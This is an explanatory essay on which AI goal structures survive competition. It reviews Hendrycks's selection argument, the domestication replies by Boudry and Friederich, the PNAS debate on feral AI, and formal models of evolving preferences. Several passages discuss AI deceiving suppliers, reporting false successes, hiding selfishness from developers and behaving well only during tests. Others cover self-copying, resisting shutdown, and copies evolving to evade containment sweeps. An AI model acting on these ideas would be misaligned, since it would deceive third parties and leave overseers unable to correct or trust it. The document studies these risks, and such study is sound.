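# Which AI goals survive competition among deployed systems

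## How AI systems are selected, and which goals are in question

An AI system in wide use has usually gone through several rounds of selection. In training, its developer strengthened some behaviors and weakened others. The developer then released it over rival versions, and customers bought it over other products. Those customers then keep it, copy its settings or drop it. Selection is any process in which some variants come to make up more of a population because of what they do. The population may consist of whole models, the written instructions that steer them, or the habits that one model acquires in training.

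One hope for AI safety is to build agents (systems that act by themselves over many steps) that show restraint. Such an agent might settle for a good enough result, pursue a goal with an end point, or keep to a rule when breaking it would bring an advantage. If restrained agents lose customers and copies to agents that always push for more, building them protects people only for a while. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish systems. Whether restrained agents can last depends on who selects the systems, how strongly they select, and whether different goals lead to different behaviour.

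### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what a population needs to evolve by natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) works mostly from a version Lewontin gave some ten years later. It requires that members of the population differ (variation), that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity), and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential fitness). The 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer gives any advantage by then.

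None of this mentions genes, and Hendrycks applies it to AI point by point. Agents can differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan, and they will differ more as companies and armies adapt general models to their own purposes. Agents inherit traits when a developer builds a new version on an old one, or when one agent imitates another. Even a model trained from scratch inherits the architecture, datasets and training environments that worked before. Systems also differ in success, since people copy and use some more than others. Hendrycks illustrates the process with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product, so counting only Chrome's users would understate its success.

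Developers' deliberate design choices can count as variation under natural selection, because Godfrey-Smith's conditions allow variation to be directed. Godfrey-Smith also holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Heredity does not require close copying, only that a successor be more like its predecessor than like a system picked at random. Culling, the mere removal of the less successful, is not enough on its own, and Godfrey-Smith treats it as only a part of evolution by natural selection. A firm that tries ten AI agents and cancels nine has only culled. Evolution begins when the surviving agent's instructions or design shape the agents that the firm tries next.

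Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for determining whether a given deployment meets the conditions. The conditions are easy to meet on purpose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty agents to do arithmetic for pay. All twenty ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. In a control version, they removed agents and chose parents at random, which kept variation and heredity but took away differing success. Without that control, drift caused by the rewording alone could be mistaken for selection.

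### The stages at which selection acts

Selection starts in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The competing variants are ways of behaving within a single model rather than separate systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares this stage to the growth of an individual organism, and the later choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

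A developer then chooses what to release. It may train many versions and release a few, and the ones it keeps become the starting point for their successors. Buyers choose next, by subscribing, renewing or cancelling, and they can act only on what they notice. Hendrycks points out that a product is more likely to spread if it is useful or merely appears useful.

The remaining stage of selection is copying among deployed agents. A user can paste a successful prompt into a new agent, and an agent with the right permissions can take over another's memories, tools or settings. Text can spread much faster than a new model, so lineages (groups of instances that inherit the same policy, such as agents with prompts copied from one another) can grow or die out while the underlying model stays the same. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes this kind of selection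 at the level of system prompts, user prompts and whole models, and counts it as domestication so long as humans set the benchmarks and control the copying. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls this a "breeder" scenario, in contrast to an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

The stages of selection can favor opposite behaviors. A grader who scores only money saved may strengthen an AI's habit of bluffing suppliers, and the customer's lawyers may later drop the product because of it. Findings about training therefore can't be assumed to hold for the market.

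Hammond and colleagues divide the possible effects of these pressures into capabilities and dispositions. They use "disposition" to mean something like a character trait, which can be largely independent of the goal a user assigns. They think competition plausibly selected for aggression, deception and spite in humans and could do the same in AI systems, especially where developers choose systems by relative performance, so that one agent's loss is another's gain. Models may also pick up dispositions from human data, such as the human tendency to assume that one side in a negotiation can gain only at the other's expense. Capabilities can grow because agents that adapt to each other keep exposing each other's weaknesses. In a simulated game of hide and seek that they cite, this led agents to use tools.

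Most of this is explicitly conjecture about advanced systems, and it leaves open whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. The type of reward matters a great deal for restrained goals, because an agent that stops at a target can consistently pass an absolute test and still rank last against other agents.

### Four goal structures

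A system's goal structure is what it pursues and in what form. Suppose a firm wants to save money and sends an AI agent to buy 1,000 office chairs listed at $100 each. The firm's wish to save money doesn't determine the form of the agent's goal.

A *maximiser* always prefers more savings to less and chooses the option it expects to save the most. A *satisficer* accepts any offer that meets a set level, called its aspiration, such as $90 a chair. An agent with a *bounded goal* cares only about savings on this order, within a budget of $95,000 and until Friday, so it has no further goal that more money, time or authority would serve. A *norm-following* agent keeps to a rule, in this case not deceiving suppliers, even when a lie would save money. Rules can be combined with the other kinds of goal, and in this example the norm-following agent also tries to save as much as it honestly can.

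| Situation | Maximiser | Satisficer | Bounded goal | Norm-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller offers $88, and the agent knows that nobody will go lower | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| A further day of searching, at little cost, would probably find $84 | Searches | Buys at $88 | Searches, if Friday is not past | Searches |
| Only an invented rival quote would bring the price down to $84, at no risk | Invents the quote | Buys at $88 | Invents the quote | Buys at $88 |
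| The order is complete, and the agent could take on the firm's other contracts | Takes them on | Stops | Stops | Takes them on |

The satisficer is honest in the third row only because an honest offer met its aspiration. If the best honest offer had been $93, a lie that brought the price down to $90 would have met the aspiration, and nothing in the satisficer's goal forbids lying. The agent with a bounded goal may also be ruthless until Friday. A bounded goal differs from a limit that someone else imposes. A maximiser whose payment card stops at $95,000 has a reason to seek a higher limit if that would win a bulk discount on other purchases, while an agent that cares only about this order has no such reason.

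A change that seems small can weaken a rule. Hendrycks imagines users who add side-constraints such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law" to a task, and less responsible companies that replace the second with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent given the weaker instruction breaks the law whenever it estimates that detection is unlikely enough, so it is no longer following a norm in the sense used here.

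### Fitness is not a goal

Fitness is the rate at which people or other systems copy, keep or expand a variant. An AI system can spread without intending to, as the lancet liver fluke does. This parasite, one of Hendrycks's examples, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and the fluke with it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, but their prompts still adapted to the market. Where output cost money, the population came to write less and also got more sums wrong, although the payment rule neither rewarded nor penalized mistakes.

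How fast a type reproduces matters as well as how many offspring it leaves. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but the faster type grows by a factor of 2 a day and the slower by √2, about 1.41. Speed could therefore help a satisficer. If it closes deals in half the time, its owner may be able to run twice as many orders through it. The net benefit depends on whether the extra orders make up for the worse price on each.

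People who select an AI system usually respond to its behavior and cost, and to its goals only as far as they affect these. In the first row of the table, all four agents buy the same chairs at the same price, so no one could tell them apart from the invoices. The same problem arises in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals earned full reward as long as the coin stayed there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the point to motives in general, since reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that could do equally well in training.

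Better testing narrows this gap by putting agents in situations where their goals diverge, but may not close it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) expect the evaluation of increasingly complex systems to be "phenotypic", meaning limited to outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for.

A goal can also spread because it occurs alongside traits that selection favors. The Price equation describes how traits change under selection. When copies are faithful, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. This covariance can be positive even if the trait doesn't contribute to fitness. For example, if the prompts that get cheap chairs also happen to contain the words "never bluff", that rule will spread whether or not it helped lower the price. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*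 (2026) applies the equation to language model training and tracks traits that undergo selection without being targets of the reward.

### Measuring the change

The standard tool for following shares in a population is the replicator equation. In the per-round form of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), it reads

p′ = p × W / W̄

where p is a type's present share, W its fitness, W̄ the average fitness of the population, and p′ the type's share in the next round. Types above the average grow and types below it shrink. When the changes per round are small, one can use a continuous version, dp/dt = p(W − W̄)/W̄.

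Suppose that half of a population are satisficers with a fitness of 0.95, and the other half are maximisers with a fitness of 1.00. Average fitness is then 0.975, and after one round the satisficers' share is 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.975, or 48.7 percent. The ratio of satisficers to maximisers is multiplied by 0.95 each round. After 50 rounds it is 0.95 to the power of 50, about 0.077, so the satisficers' share is 0.077 / 1.077, or about 7 percent. After 100 rounds their share is about 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes the 5 percent handicap, a very large population, constant fitness and no new variants.

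The same equation describes some kinds of training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out how certain standard learning rules turn into the replicator equation as the size of each update shrinks towards zero. The shares then become the probabilities that one learner takes each of its actions. Rounds differ greatly in calendar length. A training run can get through fifty updates quickly, while fifty annual contract renewals take fifty years.

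A type's fitness often depends on how common each type is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The usual example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two individuals compete for a resource worth V. Two Hawks fight until one is injured and loses C, which is greater than V. Doves share with each other but retreat from Hawks, who then take everything. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to be injured, so a Hawk's average payoff is (V − C)/2, which is negative. The two types do equally well when Hawks make up a share V/C of the population, so if C is twice V, half the population will be Hawks. Neither type eliminates the other, and a contest between maximisers and restrained agents could also end with both surviving.

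A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once common, it can drive out any rare variant. Write π(a | b) for the payoff of playing a against b. Strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, one of two things holds:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that the newcomer does worse against the established type; or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that the newcomer does equally well against the established type but worse than that type when the opponent is another newcomer.

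Some games, like rock-paper-scissors, have no such strategy. For finite populations in which variants keep arising, theorists often study stochastic stability instead, meaning what remains common in the long run.

The definition compares strategies, which are patterns of behaviour, so it does not distinguish agents that behave alike but have different goals. In a market where suppliers catch every lie, a maximiser works out that lying is unprofitable and behaves exactly like an agent with a no-deception rule. The two earn the same against every opponent, so the honest agents cannot drive the maximisers out, and the maximisers' share can rise by chance. If detection later weakens, the market will already contain agents that are willing to lie.

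The speed of this process depends on the *intensity of selection*. Hammond and colleagues use the term for how quickly agents learn to adopt the successful behaviour of their peers, or how quickly users adopt and discard agents and developers produce and replace them. A common model sets fitness equal to 1 − w + w × payoff, with w between 0 and 1. At w = 1, fitness equals payoff, so payoffs of 0.95 and 1.00 give the result above. At w = 0.2, perhaps because buyers seldom compare products, the fitnesses become 0.99 and 1.00, and satisficers still hold about 38 percent after 50 rounds. At w = 0, the shares change only by chance. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers can measure the intensity of selection, but that the result typically holds only for the population and domain they studied.

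## Arguments from biology: selfish AI or domesticated AI

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day dominate the world. Many early predictions like his treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich credit Hendrycks with a much more rigorous definition of natural selection, but they reject most of the conclusion he draws from it.

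### Two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers built altruistic agents, others would outcompete them by building less altruistic ones.

The main support for the first premise is a forecast that companies and armies will delegate work to AI because it is cheaper than human labour. They will check the output carefully at first, but stop after months without an error, and their instructions will become vaguer. A firm that used to describe each advertisement in detail will instead ask for a new campaign based on past successes, and it might give the AI a bank account and authority over other AIs to carry this out. Competitors that delegate less will fall behind. Once AI systems help to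 design their successors, people will also lose much of their control over the next generation of AI, and a generation could last only minutes.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from programs like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer whose rules engineers could inspect, to deep learning systems whose abilities often surprise their makers. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but the argument needs stronger evidence, since nobody adopted deep learning because it worked against its users. Hendrycks also allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition the argument assumes, and that a sceptic could try to show that AI systems will adapt slowly, differ little and compete weakly.

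For the second premise the examples come from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and such killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. Cooperation evolves too, so Hendrycks goes through the known routes to it and argues that none of them extends from AI to humans:

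- Reciprocity, whether through direct repayment or through reputation, lasts only while humans have something to offer in return.
- Kin selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost, and AIs are hardly related to humans at all. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion survives the correction.)
- Group selection favours groups that work well together, and a group of advanced AIs might work better without humans in it.
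- Moral reasoning would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, if those truths are good for humans, and if AIs then act on them.

The point about reciprocity is strong once AIs no longer need people. Today humans pay for the computers, write the contracts and decide what to copy, so they have a lot to offer. The second premise is therefore most convincing about a later period, while the first describes competition that has already begun. Hendrycks connects them by suggesting a feedback loop in which mildly selfish systems take some control from humans, which leaves room for more selfish ones.

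In this forecast, the agents that spread follow only weak rules. An agent that is able to break the law has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus others. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better whenever breaking the law would benefit it and nobody would notice. This reasoning holds as long as nobody treats the two agents differently. But a supplier who knows that a buyer's agent never lies may believe what it says about a rival offer and skip a costly check, so the honest agent may get a better price even though it has fewer options.

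### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. So has an AI that is so charming that its users object to its removal. AIs that help each other but not humans also count as selfish.

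An agent can be selfish in this sense whatever its goal structure. Any of the four chair-buying agents, including the satisficer, could be selfish if it spread by putting purchasing staff out of work. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that extreme goals can lower fitness. Earlier writers imagined a powerful AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible, but Hendrycks thinks such an AI would not be very fit among AIs without the same obsession. Hoarding power can also limit an agent's spread, since it may spread further by giving resources to its offspring. Both premises could therefore be true without giving maximisers any advantage over restrained agents.

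In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for relying on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wanted any model to assume that people, at least early on, will reproduce the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and that people can offer AIs contracts that tie reward to results. Under such contracts, AIs that are indifferent to risk might do the best work possible, while AIs that dislike risk would shirk to some extent. If they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

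As Cowen says, most people do not want a ruthless assistant. But they may want one that is ruthless towards others, and Cowen leaves open how much ruthlessness they would choose. The contracts also require an AI that wants something its employer can withhold. An agent with a bounded goal would stop responding to payment once it had achieved that goal.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that little follows from this, because a population can meet the conditions and still have little in common with wild animals. They use the "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which classifies populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smooth the fitness landscape is (whether small changes tend to make small differences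 to success), and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Typical wild populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Empires are marginal cases because they grow without clearly reproducing, and so are most computer viruses, because they copy themselves without mutating.

AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. Companies borrow from each other, so lines of descent tangle instead of branching like a tree. Engineers may redesign a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly takes small steps. Above all, people with some foresight decide what to vary and what to keep. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the choice of what to keep, because an intelligent selector can direct evolution even when variation is random.

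Only this last difference bears directly on selfishness. Borrowing makes descent harder to trace, but it can also help a harmful trait spread. Antibiotic resistance, for example, spreads faster because bacteria pass genes to one another.

Boudry and Friederich treat domestication as a matter of degree that depends on how far humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their reproduction have gone feral. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive individuals or keeping them from breeding, but they have also bred dogs to fight. An army that selects AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them, and Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

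Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through the argument. Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for selection that nobody directs. Hendrycks partly answers this objection in an appendix, arguing that people who appear to be in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection.

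Both sides recognise that calling a developer's choice "natural" or "artificial" selection is a matter of wording. How much freedom the developer has, though, is a factual question. Suppose that a more honest sales agent would lose its maker a tenth of its customers. A maker with large profits can release it anyway, but one close to bankruptcy may be unable to breed for honesty, even though both fully control reproduction.

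Boudry and Friederich reply with examples of dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete on their safety records, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and even its makers do not understand how it works. But breeders did not understand heredity either, and although their crops sometimes turned out poisonous, as happened with potatoes, the crops did not become selfish.

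A plane crash is visible, investigators can trace it to an airline, and customers are among the dead. These features allowed passengers and regulators to select for safety. But if an AI purchasing agent deceives a supplier, the supplier may never find out, and has no say in whether the buyer renews the agent. The aviation record is therefore better evidence about AI failures that hurt the customer than about failures that hurt third parties.

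### Hidden selfishness and AI that goes feral

Boudry and Friederich consider it close to circular to object that an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish traits, because an agent must already be selfish to have that motive. For the process to be Darwinian, AI systems would also have to grow slightly more selfish and dominant over many generations without provoking an effective response from their designers, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

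The charge of circularity works against an account of how selfishness first arises, but not against an account of how it spreads. Selection always needs an existing variant to act on, and a selfish one could come from training data or an accident of training. If developers then remove every selfish agent they detect, the selfish agents that remain will be the ones that hide their selfishness well. The second part of the reply is stronger, since it depends on how much selfishness developers fail to detect.

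Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably develop animal-like drives and resist being switched off. They illustrate this with Robotic Park, an imaginary walled jungle described by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds their successors. AI could also escape human control without falling under blind selection, because a very capable system might plan its own successors. That would be no safer for humans, but the biology of selfishness would not predict the result.

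### Many breeders or an ecosystem

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they warn of a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. Müller and colleagues think the arrival of AI that can evolve greater complexity may matter more than that of human-level AI.

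The breeder scenarios correspond to domestication, and the ecosystem scenarios to feral AI. Tierra, a simulated world, is a small example of an ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. No human scored them, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are edging towards the ecosystem side. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write a modified version of one of them, and tests the result. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. The two sides agree on how the system works. Humans still control selection, but a model produces much of the variation.

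Boudry argued against alarm in a long essay and, for a wider audience, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). PNAS then published a condensed version as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a reply from Müller and colleagues in July. Much of the exchange concerns who controls copying.

Müller and colleagues say the domestication argument assumes centralised control. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), anyone can copy and modify it cheaply, and many users and competitors then influence which versions succeed. A company may select for docility, but a platform may later select for engagement or for getting past filters, and criminals may select for skill at attack. This later selection could bring back selfish traits.

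Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, and often without a conscious plan. Their different tastes led to many different kinds of dog. A variety of selectors should therefore make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type. If criminals breed AI for attack, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

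Selectors' differing tastes prevent convergence only on traits that some of them want and others do not. A trait that helps with nearly every task can spread under all of them. Appearing more successful than it is could be such a trait for an AI, and so could being hard to replace. The remark about human intentions identifies who is to blame, but an honest agent can lose its customers to a deceptive one whether a profit-seeking firm or blind evolution produced the rival.

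### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers breed animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily people can control the animals. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because people select it for cognitive capacity, and human control depends on the gap in that capacity between humans and AI. Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that these programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

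Chess programs show that a highly skilled system can have a bounded goal. They are weaker evidence about agents that handle money, write software and deal with people, because a chess program has no move that affects its own future outside the game. The objection also holds without a drive for dominance, since buyers could lose control because they can no longer judge the work they buy.

Müller and colleagues add in their published reply that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes it even riskier to judge AI by outward behaviour alone. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that developers will probably have to judge it that way, but points out that dog breeders did so for millennia. However, a dog does not know that it is taking a temperament test, so its behaviour in the test is a fair sample of its behaviour at home. An AI may recognise a test and behave well only until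 it ends.

### Containment and evasion

Müller and colleagues argue that if AI systems escape and copy themselves, any containment short of complete success will select for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In a made-up example, an escaped agent has 100 million copies, and 100 of them carry a change that makes them harder to find. A sweep deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and 90 percent of the evasive ones, leaving about a million ordinary copies and ten evasive ones. The evasive share has risen from one in a million to one in 100,000. If all the survivors multiply equally between sweeps, about half the population will be evasive after six sweeps. This assumes that copies vary, pass on their differences and have room to grow back.

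Boudry accepts the mechanism and thinks that some AI will probably go feral at some point, but expects an arms race without a final winner. Virus writers and antivirus firms have fought for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Docile AIs would help hunt the feral ones. Boudry allows one exception to the biological pattern, early humans, who drove several large animal species to extinction.

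The malware record is weak reassurance about agents that can produce and test new versions of themselves. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases because they do not mutate. Some viruses do alter their own code, but people have written most of the new versions on both sides of this arms race. Ancestry may offer some comfort. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit the traits that earlier breeders selected. Feral AI would likewise start from a domesticated product, and how long its restraint lasted would depend on how much that restraint put it at a disadvantage.

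The two sides also disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without explicit prompting and in the other by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say this self-copying is not yet a consequence of evolution but allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

They had also asked in their first paper whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had long evolved in the wild, which AI has not. They replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes.

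Who controls copying explains only part of how these analogies turn out. It also matters who suffers when a variant behaves badly.

| Case | Who controls copying | Who suffers from a bad variant |
|---|---|---|
| Pet dogs | Breeders and owners | Largely the owners |
| Airliners | Manufacturers and airlines, under regulation | Passengers and the airline |
| Cigarettes | Tobacco companies | Smokers |
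| Computer viruses | The virus, once released | Strangers |
| Resistant bacteria | The bacteria | Patients |
| AI agents under human control | Developers and users | Users in some cases, third parties in others |

Pet dogs became gentle through selection by people who had to live with them, while cigarettes became more addictive even though humans controlled every step of their production. AI agents can resemble either case, depending on the task.

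Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry supports a narrower measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two positions reflect a disagreement about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and cites the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which COVID-19 itself caused far more often than the vaccine did.

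### Does deception serve the model?

Müller and colleagues see deceptive behaviour in language models as a sign that selectors can't tell which systems are safe. Boudry attributes most of this behaviour to storytelling. Models learn from text written by people, so a model in a story about a rogue AI continues the story, much as it would declare its love in a romance. Boudry adds that deception in the biological sense needs a "locus of interest", something whose future spread depends on the trick. A moth doesn't understand that its markings deceive, but genes for better markings leave more copies. Boudry claims that nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on how well it deceives. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI leverage over humans whether the deception evolved or emerged from training, and that the AI could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate.

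The supplier who believes an invented quote is harmed equally whether or not we call the behaviour "deception". The claim that the behaviour has no effect on which systems spread is a factual one, and it is too strong. If an agent reports a success that it did not achieve, and the customer renews the contract or copies the prompt, then false reporting has helped that lineage to spread. This is the kind of feedback that Boudry finds missing. Boudry's better argument is that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, which lowers the fitness of deceptive systems. This applies only when the deception is detected.

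Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives, including self-preservation, that persist from one situation to the next. AI systems, in Boudry's account, have narrow targets that depend on context, and they sit idle when nobody asks them for anything. These are bounded goals. If Boudry is right about present systems, restrained agents already make up most of the population, so they do not have to invade a population of maximisers. They could still lose their majority if customers come to prefer agents that pursue open-ended aims for months at a time, even if no AI goes feral.

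## Models of evolving preferences: when self-interest loses

Cowen wanted formal models, and since the early 1990s economists have built some that bear on Hendrycks's claim, partly because they doubted an older argument. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition weeds out every firm that does not behave as if it were maximising profit, whatever its managers believe they are doing. If that holds in general, an AI agent that wants anything other than its own success will lose out to competitors. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that the argument fails in almost every game of a broad class, provided the players can see one another's preferences. The preferences that win instead are often no gentler than self-interest.

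### The indirect evolutionary approach

In the Hawk-Dove game, each individual plays a fixed strategy. In a model Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992, individuals have preferences and choose whatever action best serves them. Their actions bring material payoffs, which determine which preferences spread. Selection acts on preferences only through behaviour, so Güth and Hartmut Kliemt later named this the indirect evolutionary approach. In Güth and Yaari's example, two players knew each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys the large literature that followed.

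The models assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences do. Players therefore reach a Nash equilibrium before their payoffs are counted, meaning that each player best satisfies its own preferences, given what the others do. This assumption is a reasonable first approximation for deployed AI, because an agent can adapt to a counterpart within one negotiation, while the mix of agents on the market changes over months.

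In these models, a self-interested agent wants exactly the payoff that selection rewards. The other agents also maximise, but they maximise something else, such as payoff plus a bonus for fairness or for size. When self-interested agents lose, it therefore does not follow that restraint survives competition. Satisficers, which do not maximise at all, need a different kind of model.

### Two firms and a taste for output

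Suppose that two firms sell the same product. One makes x units, the other makes y, and the market price is 12 − x − y. Production costs nothing, so the first firm's profit is (12 − x − y)x. Profit is also its fitness, since profitable firms grow and others imitate them. But managers may care about size as well as profit. A manager of type β maximises

(12 − x − y)x + βx

and a manager of type 0 wants only profit. This is the limiting case of an example in Heifetz and colleagues, who interpret β as overconfidence about the return on one's own actions.

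Against a rival that makes y units, a manager of type β does best with x = (12 + β − y)/2. If the rival's type is γ and both managers know both types, solving their two equations together gives

x = (12 + 2β − γ)/3

and a profit of (12 − β − γ)(12 + 2β − γ)/9. A higher β raises the firm's own output and lowers its rival's, because the rival expects a flooded market and cuts back. For a given γ, profit is highest at β = (12 − γ)/4. A stable type has to be the best answer to itself, so 4β = 12 − β, and β = 2.4.

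| Pairing | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two profit-maximisers | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Two managers with β = 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| Profit-maximiser and β = 2.4, types visible | 3.2 and 5.6 | 3.2 | 10.24 and 17.92 |
| Lone profit-maximiser among β = 2.4, types hidden | 3.6 and 4.8 | 3.6 | 12.96 and 17.28 |

In a population of profit-maximisers whose preferences are visible to rivals, every firm earns 16. A newcomer with a taste for output of β = 2.4 earns 17.92, so its type spreads. Profits fall as it does, until every firm has the taste for output and earns 11.52. The firms can't easily return to maximising profit, because a lone profit-maximiser now earns only 10.24 when each rival sees its type and makes 5.6 units. Selection has lowered every firm's profit, although customers pay a lower price.

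The result reverses when players cannot see each other's types. Managers with β = 2.4 expect to meet their own kind, so they make 4.8 units whoever the rival is. A profit-maximiser then makes 3.6 units and earns 12.96. Its rival earns more, 17.28, but such matches are rare while profit-maximisers are rare, so the incumbents' average stays close to 11.52. Profit-maximisers therefore invade. Once they are common, managers with β = 2.4 cannot invade in turn, because a lone one would make 5.2 units against their 4 and earn 14.56, less than their 16.

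### Visible preferences as commitments

The taste for output is an advantage only because rivals know about it. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a party to a conflict can gain by binding itself in advance, and a preference that rivals can see binds its owner in this way without a contract. The expansionist manager doesn't need to threaten anyone, because that manager really wants to flood the market.

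Whether such a commitment harms the other side depends on how the other side responds. Heifetz and colleagues let b stand for the amount by which each unit of a rival's output lowers a firm's own price. In the duopoly, b is 1. With a starting price of 12, the stable bias is 12b²/(4 + 2b − b²). If b is −0.5, each firm's output raises the other's price, as might happen with a phone maker and an app maker. The stable bias is then about 1.09, which again favours output, but now one firm's extra output leads the other to produce more too. Each earns about 66.6, compared with 64 if both simply maximised profit.

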